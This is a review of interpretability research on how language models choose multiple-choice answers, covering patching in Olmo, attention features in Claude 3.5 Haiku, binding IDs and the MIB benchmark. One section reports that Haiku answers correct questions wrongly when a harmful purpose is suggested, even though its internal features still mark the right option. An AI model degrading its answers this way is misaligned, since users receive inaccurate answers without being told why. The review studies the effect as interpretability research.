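The team used 1,000 questions each from MMLU and HellaSwag, and 105 from their own colour-copying task. In one colour question, the prompt states that corn is yellow, and the options are yellow and three other colours picked at random. The published dataset, *copycolors mcqa*, has versions with 2 to 11 options. Wong and colleagues later pointed out that a model may know the colour of corn from its training, and replaced each object's name with "this object". This change affects where the model can get "yellow" from, but the model still has to find the letter next to it.

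Each question came in twelve versions, with the right answer in each of four positions under each of three label sets: A/B/C/D, Q/Z/R/X and 1/2/3/4. A model that always picks the first label therefore averages 25% accuracy. The team reported each model's accuracy with the label set on which it scored lowest.

Many models scored perfectly or nearly perfectly on the colour task but much lower on MMLU and HellaSwag, so a general inability to bind labels can't explain their errors on the harder sets. Lee and colleagues found low HellaSwag scores with lettered lists. A model that can bind four colours to four letters probably loses most of those points by misjudging the continuations, although long continuations may be harder to bind than single words.

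### Moving the answer from A to B

The patching experiment needs two versions of a question that differ only in where the right answer stands, for example:

```
Prompt 1:  A. yellow   B. grey     C. blue   D. pink
Prompt 2:  A. grey     B. yellow   C. blue   D. pink
```

Olmo answers A to prompt 1 and B to prompt 2. The researchers copy the final position's vector from prompt 2 into a run on prompt 1, at one of the 32 layers per run, and record the output scores for the four labels. All earlier tokens keep their vectors from prompt 1.

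Olmo still answers A when the patch is applied before layer 24, but answers B when it is applied at layer 24 or later. The results on HellaSwag are nearly the same, except that patches at layers 22 and 23 have a small effect.

When the patch goes in just before layer 24, that layer's heads have the queries they would have had in prompt 2, while the keys and values at the option tokens still come from prompt 1. The answer matches prompt 1, so the query at this depth mostly doesn't contain the right option's position. It may well contain "yellow", which is the same in both prompts. The position has to come from the earlier tokens, through either their keys or their values.

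When the patch goes in after layer 24, the later heads can still attend to prompt 1's options, among which A is right. If those heads mainly attended to whichever option was marked as correct, they should bring the answer back to A, but it stays B. So after layer 24, the final position's own vector determines the choice. Wiegreffe and colleagues don't make this argument about queries and keys, but it follows from how the patch works and fits the correct-letter heads in Chinchilla, whose queries already contain the answer.

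The team then patched the outputs of the attention heads and the MLP layers separately. The effect at layer 24 comes from attention, and when they patched single heads on part of HellaSwag, they found that one head was responsible.

Sun and colleagues found a similar concentration in their work on persuasion. In Llama-3, they compared the vectors at the final position just before and just after their main head writes its output. The vectors largely overlap beforehand, whichever option the model goes on to choose, and then form four clusters, one for each option. This comparison covers only the three directions that capture most of the variation, so some trace of the choice could exist earlier in other directions. MLP layers had much smaller effects in all four model families they tested. Their search could have missed components that work the same way with or without a misleading passage.

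### From a chosen option to a high-scoring letter

Patching shows when the final position has the information that determines the answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues used vocabulary projection to see when that information takes the form of a letter. In Olmo, the largest increases for the predicted letter come at layers 26 and 29, at least two layers after the patching result. The team hypothesizes that the network needs a couple of layers to turn what layer 24 has written into higher scores for particular tokens.

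This makes the head in layer 24 look more like Chinchilla's content gatherers than like its correct-letter heads, because the content gatherers' output also contained little information about the letter itself. The team didn't report where the Olmo head attends, so the comparison is based only on the head's effects.

The important layers in Olmo are largely the same for all three sets of questions. If the model worked out the answer to an exam question in these layers, we might expect it to need more layers for MMLU than for a simple question about the colour of corn. It doesn't, which suggests that most of the difficult work happens earlier or at other tokens. However, the evidence only covers averages over questions that the model got right, and a mechanism that fails on the hardest questions could produce equally uniform averages.

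The other two models go through similar stages at different depths. Qwen has a fairly strong preference for A at layer 20, whichever letter it finally chooses, and the preference is mostly gone by layer 22. Wiegreffe and colleagues suspect that the preference arises because "A" is such a common token.

Attention and MLP layers both raise the labels' logits considerably at layer 29, but the MLP layers raise all four by about the same amount. The gap between the predicted letter and the others comes from attention in layers 26, 27 and 29. In a made-up example, the four labels start with logits of 4, 3, 3 and 3, and the only other likely token is "the", with a logit of 6.

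| Step | Logits of A, B, C, D | Probability of A | A's share among the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4, 3, 3, 3 | 11% | 48% |
| MLP layers add 5 to every label | 9, 8, 8, 8 | 46% | 48% |
| Attention adds 3 to A | 12, 8, 8, 8 | 95% | 95% |

The second step makes A far more probable but doesn't help choose between the labels. A graph of A's probability alone would therefore make the MLP layers look important to that choice. Layer 31 raises the logits of the whole vocabulary, including "the", so the probabilities don't change.

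The answer letter has to come from elsewhere in the prompt, and only attention can bring it to the final position. Attention has this role even though an MLP layer in Olmo has about twice as many parameters as the attention heads in the same layer (roughly 135 million versus 67 million).

In each layer, only one to four of Olmo's 32 attention heads write a noticeable amount to any of the labels, and these are mostly the same heads that separate the right label from the others. Some are specific to particular letters, like the single-letter heads in Chinchilla. In Qwen, similarly few heads write to the labels.

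The MLP result seems to conflict with the one for Chinchilla, where most of the MLP layers on the list promoted one or two particular letters, but the two studies measured this differently. Lieberum and colleagues subtracted the average over the four labels, so an MLP layer that raises all of them equally would not have appeared on their list. The Olmo figures are averages over questions with different right answers, which could hide a layer that helps A and hurts C. The models themselves may also differ in this respect.

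Worked examples in the prompt mostly affect the total score of the labels. With three examples, Olmo's last layers raise the scores of all the labels, and the predicted label ends up with nearly all the probability. Without examples, the labels don't score as far above the rest of the vocabulary, but Olmo's accuracy is similar. The model can evidently rank the four letters well without giving them a high total probability.

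### Letters that aren't in the prompt

When the labels are Q, Z, R and X, the intermediate layers of Olmo and Qwen give some probability to A, B, C and D, even though the prompt doesn't use these as labels. The scores then switch abruptly to the labels in the prompt, at layer 29 in Olmo and layer 23 in Qwen. The same happens when the labels are O, E, B and P. Wiegreffe and colleagues don't report such a switch for Llama.

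The early letters could have two explanations. The network might have identified the first option as correct and converted it to A, the usual label for a first option, before changing this to Q. Or it might only have detected a multiple-choice question and raised the letters that usually answer one, without linking any of them to a particular option. To tell which, we would need to know whether A rises more than B, C and D when the first option is right.

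Patching gives better evidence. In the experiment with corn, the right answer moved from first to second place while the labels stayed the same, and layer 24 was decisive. The opposite test kept the right answer in place and changed the labels from letters to numbers. The new label won only if the patch went in at layer 29 or later.

| What differs between the prompts | Layer at which the patch changes Olmo's answer |
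|---|---|
| Place of the right answer (labels stay A to D) | 24 |
| Labels (place stays the same) | 29 |

In a footnote, the team suggests as a possible explanation that layer 24 encodes the position of the answer and layer 29 encodes the label token at that position. Suppose the final position contains only "first option" after layer 24. If we copy that vector from a prompt with letters into one with numbers, the later layers retrieve the first label in the new prompt, which is 1. After layer 29 the vector already contains A, so the patch carries that letter into the new prompt. The retrieve-and-label account predicts this order.

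The model also doesn't have to go through A to D to reach the answer. With labels 1 to 4, the scores of A, B, C and D stay negligible throughout, yet layer 29 is still decisive. With ordinary labels, the score of the right letter already rises at layer 26. The network may have a shortcut for familiar letters, in which "first option" leads to A without a lookup, and layer 29 must then override it when the prompt uses other labels. Chinchilla's correct-letter heads similarly combined an option's place with its letter.

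This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Each of the two experiments changes only one thing, but a stricter test of a position code would change the place and the labels together.

Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that the late switch could explain why some models struggle with unusual labels. In Olmo, the switch comes near the end of the network's 32 layers, so few layers remain to strengthen the new label.

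### When Olmo learns the format

Ai2, the institute that developed Olmo, saved copies of the model (checkpoints) throughout its training, and the researchers tested a series of them on the colour task. Accuracy jumps from near chance to near 100% somewhere between steps 80,000 and 100,000 of about 652,000, roughly 12% to 15% of the way through training. Ai2 says the 7B model trained on 2.75 trillion tokens, so if every step used the same number of tokens, the jump happened between roughly 340 and 420 billion tokens. Some of the checkpoints that have just learned the format still do badly on MMLU and HellaSwag.

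The gaps between the labels' scores keep growing long after this. At 100,000 and 200,000 steps, the right letter usually has the highest score, but only by a small margin. If it leads three equal rivals by 0.5 logits, it gets 35% of the probability among the labels, and if it leads by 5, it gets 98%. A tester who only takes the highest-scoring letter counts both as correct. The team thinks these small margins may explain why Ruizhe Li and Yanjun Gao earlier found that changing a single vector in GPT-2's MLP layers could greatly reduce its bias towards A, since a small change can alter which letter scores highest when the scores are nearly tied.

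Even at the end of training, the margins on the harder datasets are smaller and vary more than on the colour task, including on questions the model gets right. So a small margin could come from uncertainty about the answer that carries over into the letter scores, rather than from poor label binding.

Other models learn the format at very different points. *SmolLM2* (2025) describes a model with 1.7 billion parameters that scored above 25% on lettered MMLU questions after a training stage running from 6 to 8 trillion tokens. Its developers took this as a sign that long training can give small models an ability usually associated with larger ones. *IronLLM* (2026) compares two runs early in training. On MMLU and two Chinese exam benchmarks, accuracy with lettered options fluctuates around 25%, while the cloze scores are smooth and clearly separate the two runs. The models are therefore learning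 something about the answers before they can choose a letter. Exam questions don't isolate label binding as well as the colour task does, so the SmolLM2 result doesn't show that the model learned to bind labels between 6 and 8 trillion tokens.

### Several labels near the top at once

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, describe the same layers in terms that sound more like a comparison. They tested GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B on MMLU and three other tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as labelling a film review positive or negative, with four worked examples in each prompt. They used the tuned lens, a variant of vocabulary projection, to track the average rank of every valid label from layer to layer.

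They found two phases, which they call option-collection and option-reasoning. Option-collection takes place in the first half of the network, where the valid labels rise from far down the vocabulary ranking to the top. Option-reasoning takes place in the second half, where the labels trade places until one comes out first. On MMLU, Pythia's leading letter keeps changing in this second phase, with some preference for A in the middle layers. On the film reviews, "positive" is ahead on average until the last layer.

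To test this without the lens, the researchers took the vector at the final position from a film-review prompt and inserted it at the same layer in a run on an MMLU question. The model still answers with A, B, C or D when this is done at an early layer, but at a late layer it answers "positive" or "negative", which makes no sense for the MMLU question. All four models behave in roughly this way.

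They also used the lens to predict where the change should happen, taking the first layer at which the valid labels occupy all the top ranks (the top four for MMLU, the top two for film reviews). The prediction worked for three of the models, but the predicted layer was too late for Llama3-8B. In that model's middle layers, "neutral", which isn't an allowed answer, often takes one of the top two places on film reviews. On MMLU, three of the four letters reach the top early, but a lower-case letter sometimes takes the place of the fourth.

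The patching test is good evidence that the set of possible answers is fixed at the final position at some depth and that later layers don't undo this. It is weaker evidence about what happens afterwards, because the researchers used the test only to count whether the output was a letter or a sentiment word, not which letter or word it was. The result would be the same whether the vector from the film review already contained the answer "positive" or contained both candidates and later layers chose between them.

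A model can rank several answer letters near the top without comparing the options. The letters may be there only because the prompt calls for a letter, just as the earliest layers in this study favour very common words before they have much context. Olmo provides stronger evidence of this, because A, B, C and D gained probability even when the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X. The averages also cover many questions, so the leading letter can change from layer to layer without the model switching between answers on any one question.

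The model is comparing the options if each label's score depends on how well its option fits the question, but the labels' ranks can't establish that. The lens is also trained to predict the model's final output from an intermediate vector, so it might turn early signs that a letter is coming into high ranks for all four letters. Gupta and colleagues found that the lens doesn't exaggerate common words, but they tested it on ordinary text, so it might still exaggerate answer labels.

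The larger problem is that both studies look mainly at the final position. Wong and colleagues object that this can miss a choice the model has made earlier in the prompt. Suppose Olmo has already chosen "yellow" by the end of the line with "pink". The head in layer 24 could then copy that choice from there, which would produce the patching result that was observed. The result would be the same if the head itself compared "yellow" with the four colours and attended to the best match. To distinguish these two explanations, researchers have to intervene on the option tokens, before the final position.

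## Features that mark an option as correct

In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic intervened on the option tokens of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released the year before, to fill a gap in their earlier work. They had been drawing attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how the signals inside a model influence each other on one prompt. To keep the arithmetic simple, they had treated every head's attention weights as fixed numbers. On a multiple-choice question with the answer B, the graph had a strong link from the label B in the prompt to the letter B in the output. This showed where the letter came from, but not why the heads attended to option B.

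### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

The new method starts by breaking the residual stream into *features*, directions that become active in contexts with something recognisable in common, such as the names of aunts and uncles. To find them, the team trains a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. If x_q is the vector at the position that attends and x_k is the vector at a position it could attend to, then

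```
x_q = Σ_i a_i · f_i + b + e_q
x_k = Σ_j c_j · f_j + b + e_k
```

Here f_i and f_j are features, a_i and c_j are their activations, b is a constant bias, and e_q and e_k are errors, the parts of the vectors that the features fail to capture. Without the scaling by √d, the attention score is the product of the query and the key:

```
score = (W_Q · x_q) · (W_K · x_k)
      = x_qᵀ · W_QK · x_k        with W_QK = W_Qᵀ · W_K
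```

Putting the two sums into this formula and multiplying out gives

```
score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i · c_j · (f_iᵀ · W_QK · f_j)
      + terms that contain the bias or an error
```

Each term in the double sum pairs one query-side feature with one key-side feature. The term is large if both features are active and the head's weights connect them, and it can be negative. Since the terms add up to the score, researchers can sort them by size to see which pairs made the head attend to a token. The Chinchilla team's split into averages and deviations uses the same algebra, but with only two pieces on each side.

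A head can attend strongly to a token without affecting the answer, so the team also computes how much of each link in the graph runs through each head. This amount depends on the activations of the two linked features, how strongly the head's copying weights connect them, and the attention weight between the two positions. The team then examines only the heads that carry a large share of the link they want to explain.

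The method has some independent support, though not from multiple-choice questions. Kamath and colleagues also used the method to study how Haiku completes a sentence about the opposite of "small". *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) traces a similar prompt in a model with sparser attention, and its results agree with theirs.

### The year World War II ended

The multiple-choice case is a single question:

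```
In what year did World War II end?
(A) 1776
(B) 1945
(C) 1865
Answer: (
```

Haiku answers B. From their earlier graph, the team had hypothesized that it does this in three steps. First, the network copies the letter B forward to the token "1945", where a correct-answer feature also becomes active. Then, at the final position, another feature makes certain heads attend to "1945" and copy the B stored there. Finally, this B leads later heads to attend to the label B itself.

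Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found in *HeadVis* that a fairly small group of heads carries the link from option B to the output. In these heads, the correct-answer feature on the key side interacts with a query feature that the team describes as being about to answer a multiple-choice question, and with the query's bias, which is the same on every prompt. These heads therefore always tend to attend to correct answers, and more strongly when the model has to answer a multiple-choice question. The team's diagram of the mechanism also includes features for incorrect answers.

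Suppose, as a made-up example, that the correct-answer feature has an activation of 2.0 on "1945" and 0.2 on each of the other years. For each unit of that activation, the bias in the query adds 0.5 to the attention score and the multiple-choice feature in the query adds 1.5.

| Option | Activation | Score from the bias | Score from both | Attention with the bias only | Attention with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
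| A. 1776 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 22% | 3% |
| B. 1945 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 55% | 95% |
| C. 1865 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 22% | 3% |

The multiple-choice feature concentrates the head's attention much more strongly on one option, but it would do the same if A or C were correct. Only the keys determine which option gets the most attention, as with the first head in the opening section's example.

To test this, Kamath and colleagues changed the correct-answer feature on the key side. They first lowered it on B's tokens, then also raised it on either A's or C's tokens. The answer moved to whichever option had the feature raised. They counted an option's tokens from the start of its content to the start of the next option's content, so B's tokens include the label C.

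This is the clearest evidence so far that the network attaches scores to options. The changes were made at the options themselves, rather than at the final position as in the Olmo patches, and the network chose whichever option had the stronger signal.

This evidence still comes from only one prompt. The steering tests also set the scores by hand, so they show that the heads respond to a score on A or C, but not that the network had computed a useful score there. If the scores are graded, 1865 might score higher than 1776, since the American Civil War ended in 1865. The stricter test described earlier, which lowers only the score of 1945, would show whether the model then picks the more plausible of the two remaining years.

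The method also explains each score separately, so it doesn't show how positions compete. Kamath and colleagues can compute the scores at other positions, including the negative terms, but they have to search through them by hand to learn why a head did not attend to another token. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) makes the same point about scores before the softmax, which can't show which key wins. Luger and colleagues give the example of a head that attends to one kind of token if it is present and otherwise to another. The head only needs to give the first kind a higher score, and a researcher who examines one pair of tokens at a time would miss this. A head that chooses the best of several options would work similarly.

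### How an option gets its score

In Haiku's graph, the correct-answer feature gets input from a feature on the token "1945", which represents 1945 in the context of the end of World War II, and from features for the end of the war on the tokens of the question. If the correct-answer feature is a score, the model seems to compute it by combining the option with the question. The team couldn't work out how, because much of the input from other tokens was in the error terms.

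The correct-answer feature could arise in two ways. The network might recall 1945 while it reads the question and then mark whichever option matches, in which case the feature would result from retrieval. Alternatively, it might check each year against the question without first producing an answer of its own. Either process would put a strong signal on "1945" and produce the same results in the steering tests.

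In the same article, Kamath and colleagues describe a related experiment with yes-or-no questions. They asked Haiku whether the colour of a banana is yellow, or whether it is red. They found that some heads, which they call concordance heads, respond when two things fit together, and others, which they call discordance heads, respond when they don't. The colour is on the query side and the banana on the key side. Yellow and banana together raise the scores of the concordance heads and lower those of the discordance heads, while red and banana have the opposite effect. The team had expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence of this.

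When the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the queries of these heads, the answer changed from yes to no. Scaling the output of a single head could also change the answer. The researchers needed larger changes to get from no to yes than from yes to no. They suggest that several heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, and that a single clear mismatch is enough to reject it.

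The same heads seem to check sums. When Haiku is asked whether 18 + 5 = 23, a feature for numbers that are five apart is active on "23", and this feature matches the "5" in the question. Here too, the team saw no clear sign that the model calculates 23 and compares it with the number given.

If Haiku evaluates the options of a multiple-choice question in this way, it could score each one without first finding the answer, which would support the score-and-compare account. But nobody has traced the correct-answer feature on "1945" back to concordance heads, and a year the model knows well may be easier to recall than to check. Errors in the feature dictionary make this tracing harder, so a method that doesn't use a dictionary would be a useful cross-check. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a method,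 which splits the space shared by queries and keys into a small number of interpretable components.

### Why the labels in Chinchilla had no such signal

The result for Haiku appears to contradict the one for Chinchilla. In Haiku, the keys carry the information about which option is correct, and the query is the same whatever the answer. In Chinchilla's correct-letter heads, the keys alone did not single out the right label, and the query had to change with the answer.

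The two teams looked at different tokens, however. Chinchilla's correct-letter heads attend to the labels, which come before the content and so can't reflect whether it is right. The heads in Haiku attend to the content and the tokens that follow it, where that information can be present. The last step hypothesized for Haiku also resembles the Chinchilla result, since the B copied from "1945" is supposed to lead later heads to the label B. On this reading, the Haiku study describes how the network selects an option, and the Chinchilla study describes how it then looks up the letter.

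If this is right, Chinchilla should have a similar signal in the keys at the ends of its options, where the content-gatherer heads attend. Lieberum and colleagues didn't split the scores of those heads, so their results don't show whether it does. If the heads themselves match the question against the options, as the team suspected, the options wouldn't need a correctness signal beforehand.

The evidence is stronger in the open models that Sun and colleagues studied, where a single direction in the keys largely controls which option the main heads select. They found that the matching part of the query was positive on every prompt they evaluated. It can therefore make the attention sharper or flatter, like the multiple-choice feature in the example above, but to a good approximation it can't change which option ranks first.

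They tested this by removing the signal from all the keys and then adding a strong one at the end of a single target option. Each of the four options was the target in turn, so the model would choose the target 25% of the time if the method had no effect.

| Model | Share of cases in which the model chose the target |
|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 56% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 76% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 88% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90% |

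Adding a signal of the same strength in random directions left the share at about 25%. These figures are for factual questions. When the models had to choose the best of four web documents, the rates were somewhat different but still far above 25%. In Llama-3, the answer did not follow the signal in almost half the cases, so other heads or other directions must also matter there.

Sun and colleagues found these heads by studying persuasion, so they also tested whether the heads matter when nobody is trying to mislead the model. They used pairs of prompts in which one prompt includes additional facts that change the right answer from "cannot be determined" to a specific person or group. In both Llama-3 and Gemma-3, the head with the largest effect was again the one from the persuasion study. Copying only that head's output from the prompt with the facts into the prompt without them produced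 the new answer in 45% of cases in Llama-3 and 47% in Gemma-3. In Qwen3, the best head did so in only 6%.

Judging by the evidence from these models, the two studies probably describe different stages, at least when the question comes before the options. That evidence can't establish this for Chinchilla, and no study has yet traced a single question through one model, from the score on an option to the attention on its label. *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* argues that features marking an option as correct can't be the whole mechanism, since models can also answer when the question comes last.

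### What else these heads do

Anthropic's researchers call the heads that follow the correct-answer feature *answer selection heads*. Luger and colleagues studied one of them on ordinary text. None of the examples that activated it most strongly was a multiple-choice question. The head was also involved when the model classified the sentiment of a text, and in a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, it attended to content the model had already marked as relevant and copied the information stored there.

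Each of these tasks involves different features. For instance, the query feature for multiple choice is never active together with the key feature for sentiment. In the residual stream, the correct-answer feature is almost perpendicular to the other features that mark relevant content, but the head's key weights map them close together. The head seems to respond to a correct option as one of several kinds of relevant content.

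The team's best guess is that the head has a single general function, identifying what the model is about to mention and helping repeat it. They aren't fully convinced because they examined only a handful of examples and don't yet have a description precise enough to test on the rest.

This makes the head look less specialised for judging answers. It would attend to an option marked as relevant whether the network had scored every option or had found one answer and marked only that. The head's softmax compares the marks in both cases. To find out whether the network compares how well the options fit, researchers have to look at how strong the marks are on the options the model doesn't choose, and at what happens when the model doesn't choose the most strongly marked option.

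### A right answer that the model doesn't give

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, wrote 129 two-option questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. When they put a statement before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, the model answered only 62 correctly (48.1%). The team calls these results preliminary.

One possible explanation is that the statement changes which option the model treats as correct. To check, the researchers added up the activation of the correct-answer feature over the tokens of each option. The total was lower than without the harmful purpose, but it was still higher on the right option in about 93% of cases. The wrong option had the higher total on only about nine questions. Even if the model got all nine wrong, it also gave the wrong letter on around 58 questions where the right option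 had the higher total.

In the World War II example, the model chose the correct option, so the feature could have been marking whichever option the model was going to output. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, the correct option and the chosen one differ, and the feature mostly stays with the correct one. The feature therefore doesn't simply mark the upcoming output, and evaluating the options and selecting one must be at least partly separate steps.

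The selection goes wrong in the attention heads. With the harmful purpose in the prompt, the answer selection heads attend about equally to both options, and often slightly more to the wrong one. This doesn't fit the other explanation the researchers considered, that the heads still pick the right option and a later part of the network reverses the choice. Attention split this way should give an accuracy close to the 50% of random guessing. If the model reliably picked out the right answer in order to avoid it, accuracy would have been close to zero.

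The formula for the attention score helps explain how this can happen. The pairing of the correct-answer feature with the multiple-choice feature still raises the right option's score, but signals related to harm and refusal add negative terms to the same sum, which can cancel that option's lead. These signals hardly interact directly with the correct-answer feature. Intervening on them restored most of the lost accuracy, which is good evidence that they cause the errors.

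The heads therefore compare total scores, to which correctness is only one contribution. A model can choose an option with a lower correctness score if other terms outweigh the difference. This fits the score-and-compare account better than one in which the network finds a single answer and then only needs its label, because the wrong option must have been available to these heads for comparison. However, each question had only two options, so the network had to keep just one alternative available, and the experiment can't show how it would rank several wrong options.

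The separation also isn't complete, since the correct-answer feature was weaker when the prompt mentioned a harmful purpose. This could explain some of the errors, because the negative terms would outweigh a weaker signal more easily. Goel and colleagues also found that the error terms, which their features don't explain, interact with the refusal signal, but they haven't worked out how.

The base model, the version before Anthropic trained it to act as an assistant, answered all 129 questions correctly even with the harmful purpose in the prompt, so the effect must have appeared during the later training. Goel and colleagues don't know whether that training created the interference in these heads or used a mechanism the base model already had.

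## Choosing a position first and a letter second

When an attention head selects an option, it has to copy information that lets the network output a letter. It could copy the letter itself, or only the option's position in the list, so that later layers have to find the label there. The Olmo experiments suggested that heads copy the position, but none of them changed the position and the labels together. Copying positions also requires a code for "third option" that works whatever the labels are, and research on a more general problem had already found a candidate.

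### How models keep track of what belongs together

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave LLaMA 30B short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand. They asked which city Bob lives in. To answer Bangkok, the model must link Bob to Thailand rather than France. That link appears only in the text, so the model can't have learned it in training and must store it in its activations.

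They proposed that the model adds the same tag, a *binding ID*, to both members of a pair:

```
vector at "Bob"      = Bob      + tag 2
vector at "Thailand" = Thailand + tag 2
```

The network answers by finding the country whose tag matches Bob's. If the tags are vectors that the network adds, swapping them should change which country it pairs with each person. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between two tags from 500 sample texts and used it to swap the tags of the two countries. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the network now paired Alice with Thailand. When they also swapped the tags of the two people, accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

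In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found that these tags mostly encode order. A few directions in the activations represent whether an item came first, second or third, and changing a vector along these directions changes which items the model pairs. They called this signal an *ordering ID*. In a list of options, it would encode each option's position. They didn't identify the heads that produce or read it. Later, in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee and colleagues located binding features in the query-key space of heads in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes a binding subspace that keeps its overall structure when the sentences of a text are reordered.

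Feng and Steinhardt also tried one multiple-choice task, and their tags didn't explain it. They listed two options, "Negative" and "Positive", before a film review, and asked a fine-tuned model, Tulu 13B, for the label of the option that fitted the review. In one prompt "Negative" was labelled C and "Positive" A, and in the other the labels were swapped. Copying the vectors at the ends of the options from one prompt to the other was almost enough to switch the answers. The options came in the same order in both prompts, so a tag for an option's place would have been the same in both, and copying it would have changed nothing. The vectors at the end of each option must therefore have carried its label. Feng and Steinhardt call this *direct binding*.

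### Position codes in longer lists

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested how far a position code can explain retrieval when the list gets longer. They used pairs of prompts like these:

```
Prompt 1: Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie,
          Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
Prompt 2: Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam,
          Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?
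```

Researchers copied the final position's vector from prompt 2 into prompt 1, at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer. The model's answer then depends on what the vector contains.

| Content of the copied vector | Answer to prompt 1 |
|---|---|
| The place of the pair ("second") | jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the answer (pie) | pie |
| Nothing the model uses | tea |

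Nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, used a mixture of all three signals. When the list contained 20 groups of items, position alone determined Gemma-2 2B's answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and many of the others were items from neighbouring groups. A formula that combined the three signals predicted the model's output probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula with only an exact position code reached 0.44, worse than treating all the items as equally likely (0.50).

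A pointer to "pie" is hard to tell apart from the word "pie" itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore used the word "cod" in prompt 2 but not in prompt 1. If the vector they copied from prompt 2 into prompt 1 already contained the answer, the model would output "cod". It did so only when they copied the vector one layer later. So before that layer the vector held a pointer, which fails if its target is missing from the prompt.

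With only four options, a position code should be fairly reliable. It is also harder to avoid using one when each label comes before its option's text. The causal mask prevents the label token from taking in information from that text, so a head can't find the right label by searching the label tokens for "green". Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that when the item to retrieve comes first in its group, models supplement its position with a direct pointer. They didn't test lettered options, but a label also comes first in its group. The network could also carry the label forward to the option's text, as in direct binding.

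### A causal model with two variables

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested for a position code in multiple-choice questions as part of *MIB*, a benchmark that compares interpretability methods. They started from a hypothesis about what the network computes:

```
position = place of the right option in the list
answer   = label printed at that place
```

They deliberately left open how the network arrives at the position. The first line of their causal model is just a table that assigns a number from 1 to 4 to every prompt. A network that scores all four options and a network that recalls the answer and then finds it in the list could both fit this model perfectly. The benchmark therefore tests only what happens after the position is chosen.

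One of its pairs of prompts shows how the test works. Both prompts state that salmon meat is pink and ask for its colour.

```
Prompt 1:  A. gray   B. black   C. white   D. pink
Prompt 2:  E. gray   Z. black   F. pink    L. white
```

The right answer is D in prompt 1 and F in prompt 2. From the run on prompt 2, the researchers take the part of a vector that supposedly encodes the position, and they insert it into the run on prompt 1. In the causal model, this changes the position from 4 to 3, so the network should answer C, the third label in prompt 1, even though that option (white) is wrong and C isn't a label in prompt 2. If the inserted part contained the finished letter, the answer would be F. If it contained only "pink", or nothing that the network uses, the answer would stay D. This test is stricter than the Olmo experiments because the position and the labels change together.

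The score is the share of such pairs on which the network gives the answer that the causal model predicts. Mueller and colleagues only used questions that the network answered correctly in both the original and changed versions. They looked for the position of the correct option in every layer, both at that option's label and at the last token, and compared several ways of choosing which part of the vector to swap. The simplest method swaps the whole vector. Others train a mask that selects some of its entries, principal components or sparse autoencoder features. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns its own directions, 16 for the position, and trains them so that swaps have the predicted effect.

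The table gives each method's score for the position in its best layer, with the average over all layers in brackets. The colour questions are like the one about salmon, and the science questions come from ARC-Easy, the easier part of a set of school exam questions.

| Method | Colour, Gemma-2 2B | Colour, Llama 3.1 8B | Colour, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Science, Gemma-2 2B | Science, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
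| DAS | 93 (77) | 91 (77) | 100 (78) | 88 (76) | 84 (74) |
| Selected entries | 84 (63) | 73 (66) | 99 (60) | 80 (63) | 82 (69) |
| Principal components | 81 (52) | 74 (53) | 100 (54) | 81 (64) | 83 (72) |
| Autoencoder features | 65 (51) | 65 (58) | – | 70 (54) | 67 (55) |
| Whole vector | 77 (44) | 68 (46) | 99 (49) | 74 (43) | 72 (47) |

These scores average over three kinds of pairs, in which only the position changes, only the labels change, or both change. When only the labels change, the position stays the same, so the causal model predicts the original answer and a swap that does nothing gets the pair right. If the three kinds count equally, such a swap scores about 33%. A swap that copies over a finished letter also scores about 33%, because it gives the predicted answer only when the labels are the same in both prompts. The whole vector's averages of 43 to 49% are therefore not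 much better than transferring no position code, but the best DAS scores are far above what either of these swaps would score.

DAS's training rewards it for confirming the hypothesis, which gives it an advantage, but it can't confirm just any hypothesis. When Mueller and colleagues used it to look for a "carry the one" variable in two-digit addition, the best score was 65% in Llama and 35% in Gemma, and they concluded that the networks may not have such a variable. A bigger concern is that there were only 110 colour questions for training and 50 in each test set. Qwen's perfect score is probably based on even fewer, since the model answered only 60% of these questions correctly when the right option moved and the labels became random letters.

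In Gemma's middle layers, DAS finds the correct option's place in the list first at that option's label token and then at the final token. This is consistent with the causal mask because the researchers picked out the label token as the correct one. The token only needs to contain its own place in the list, which the network can pass on once it has chosen that option. Similarly, the label token contains its own letter from the first layer, so the fact that DAS can swap the letter in almost every layer doesn't mean that the network has chosen an answer from the start.

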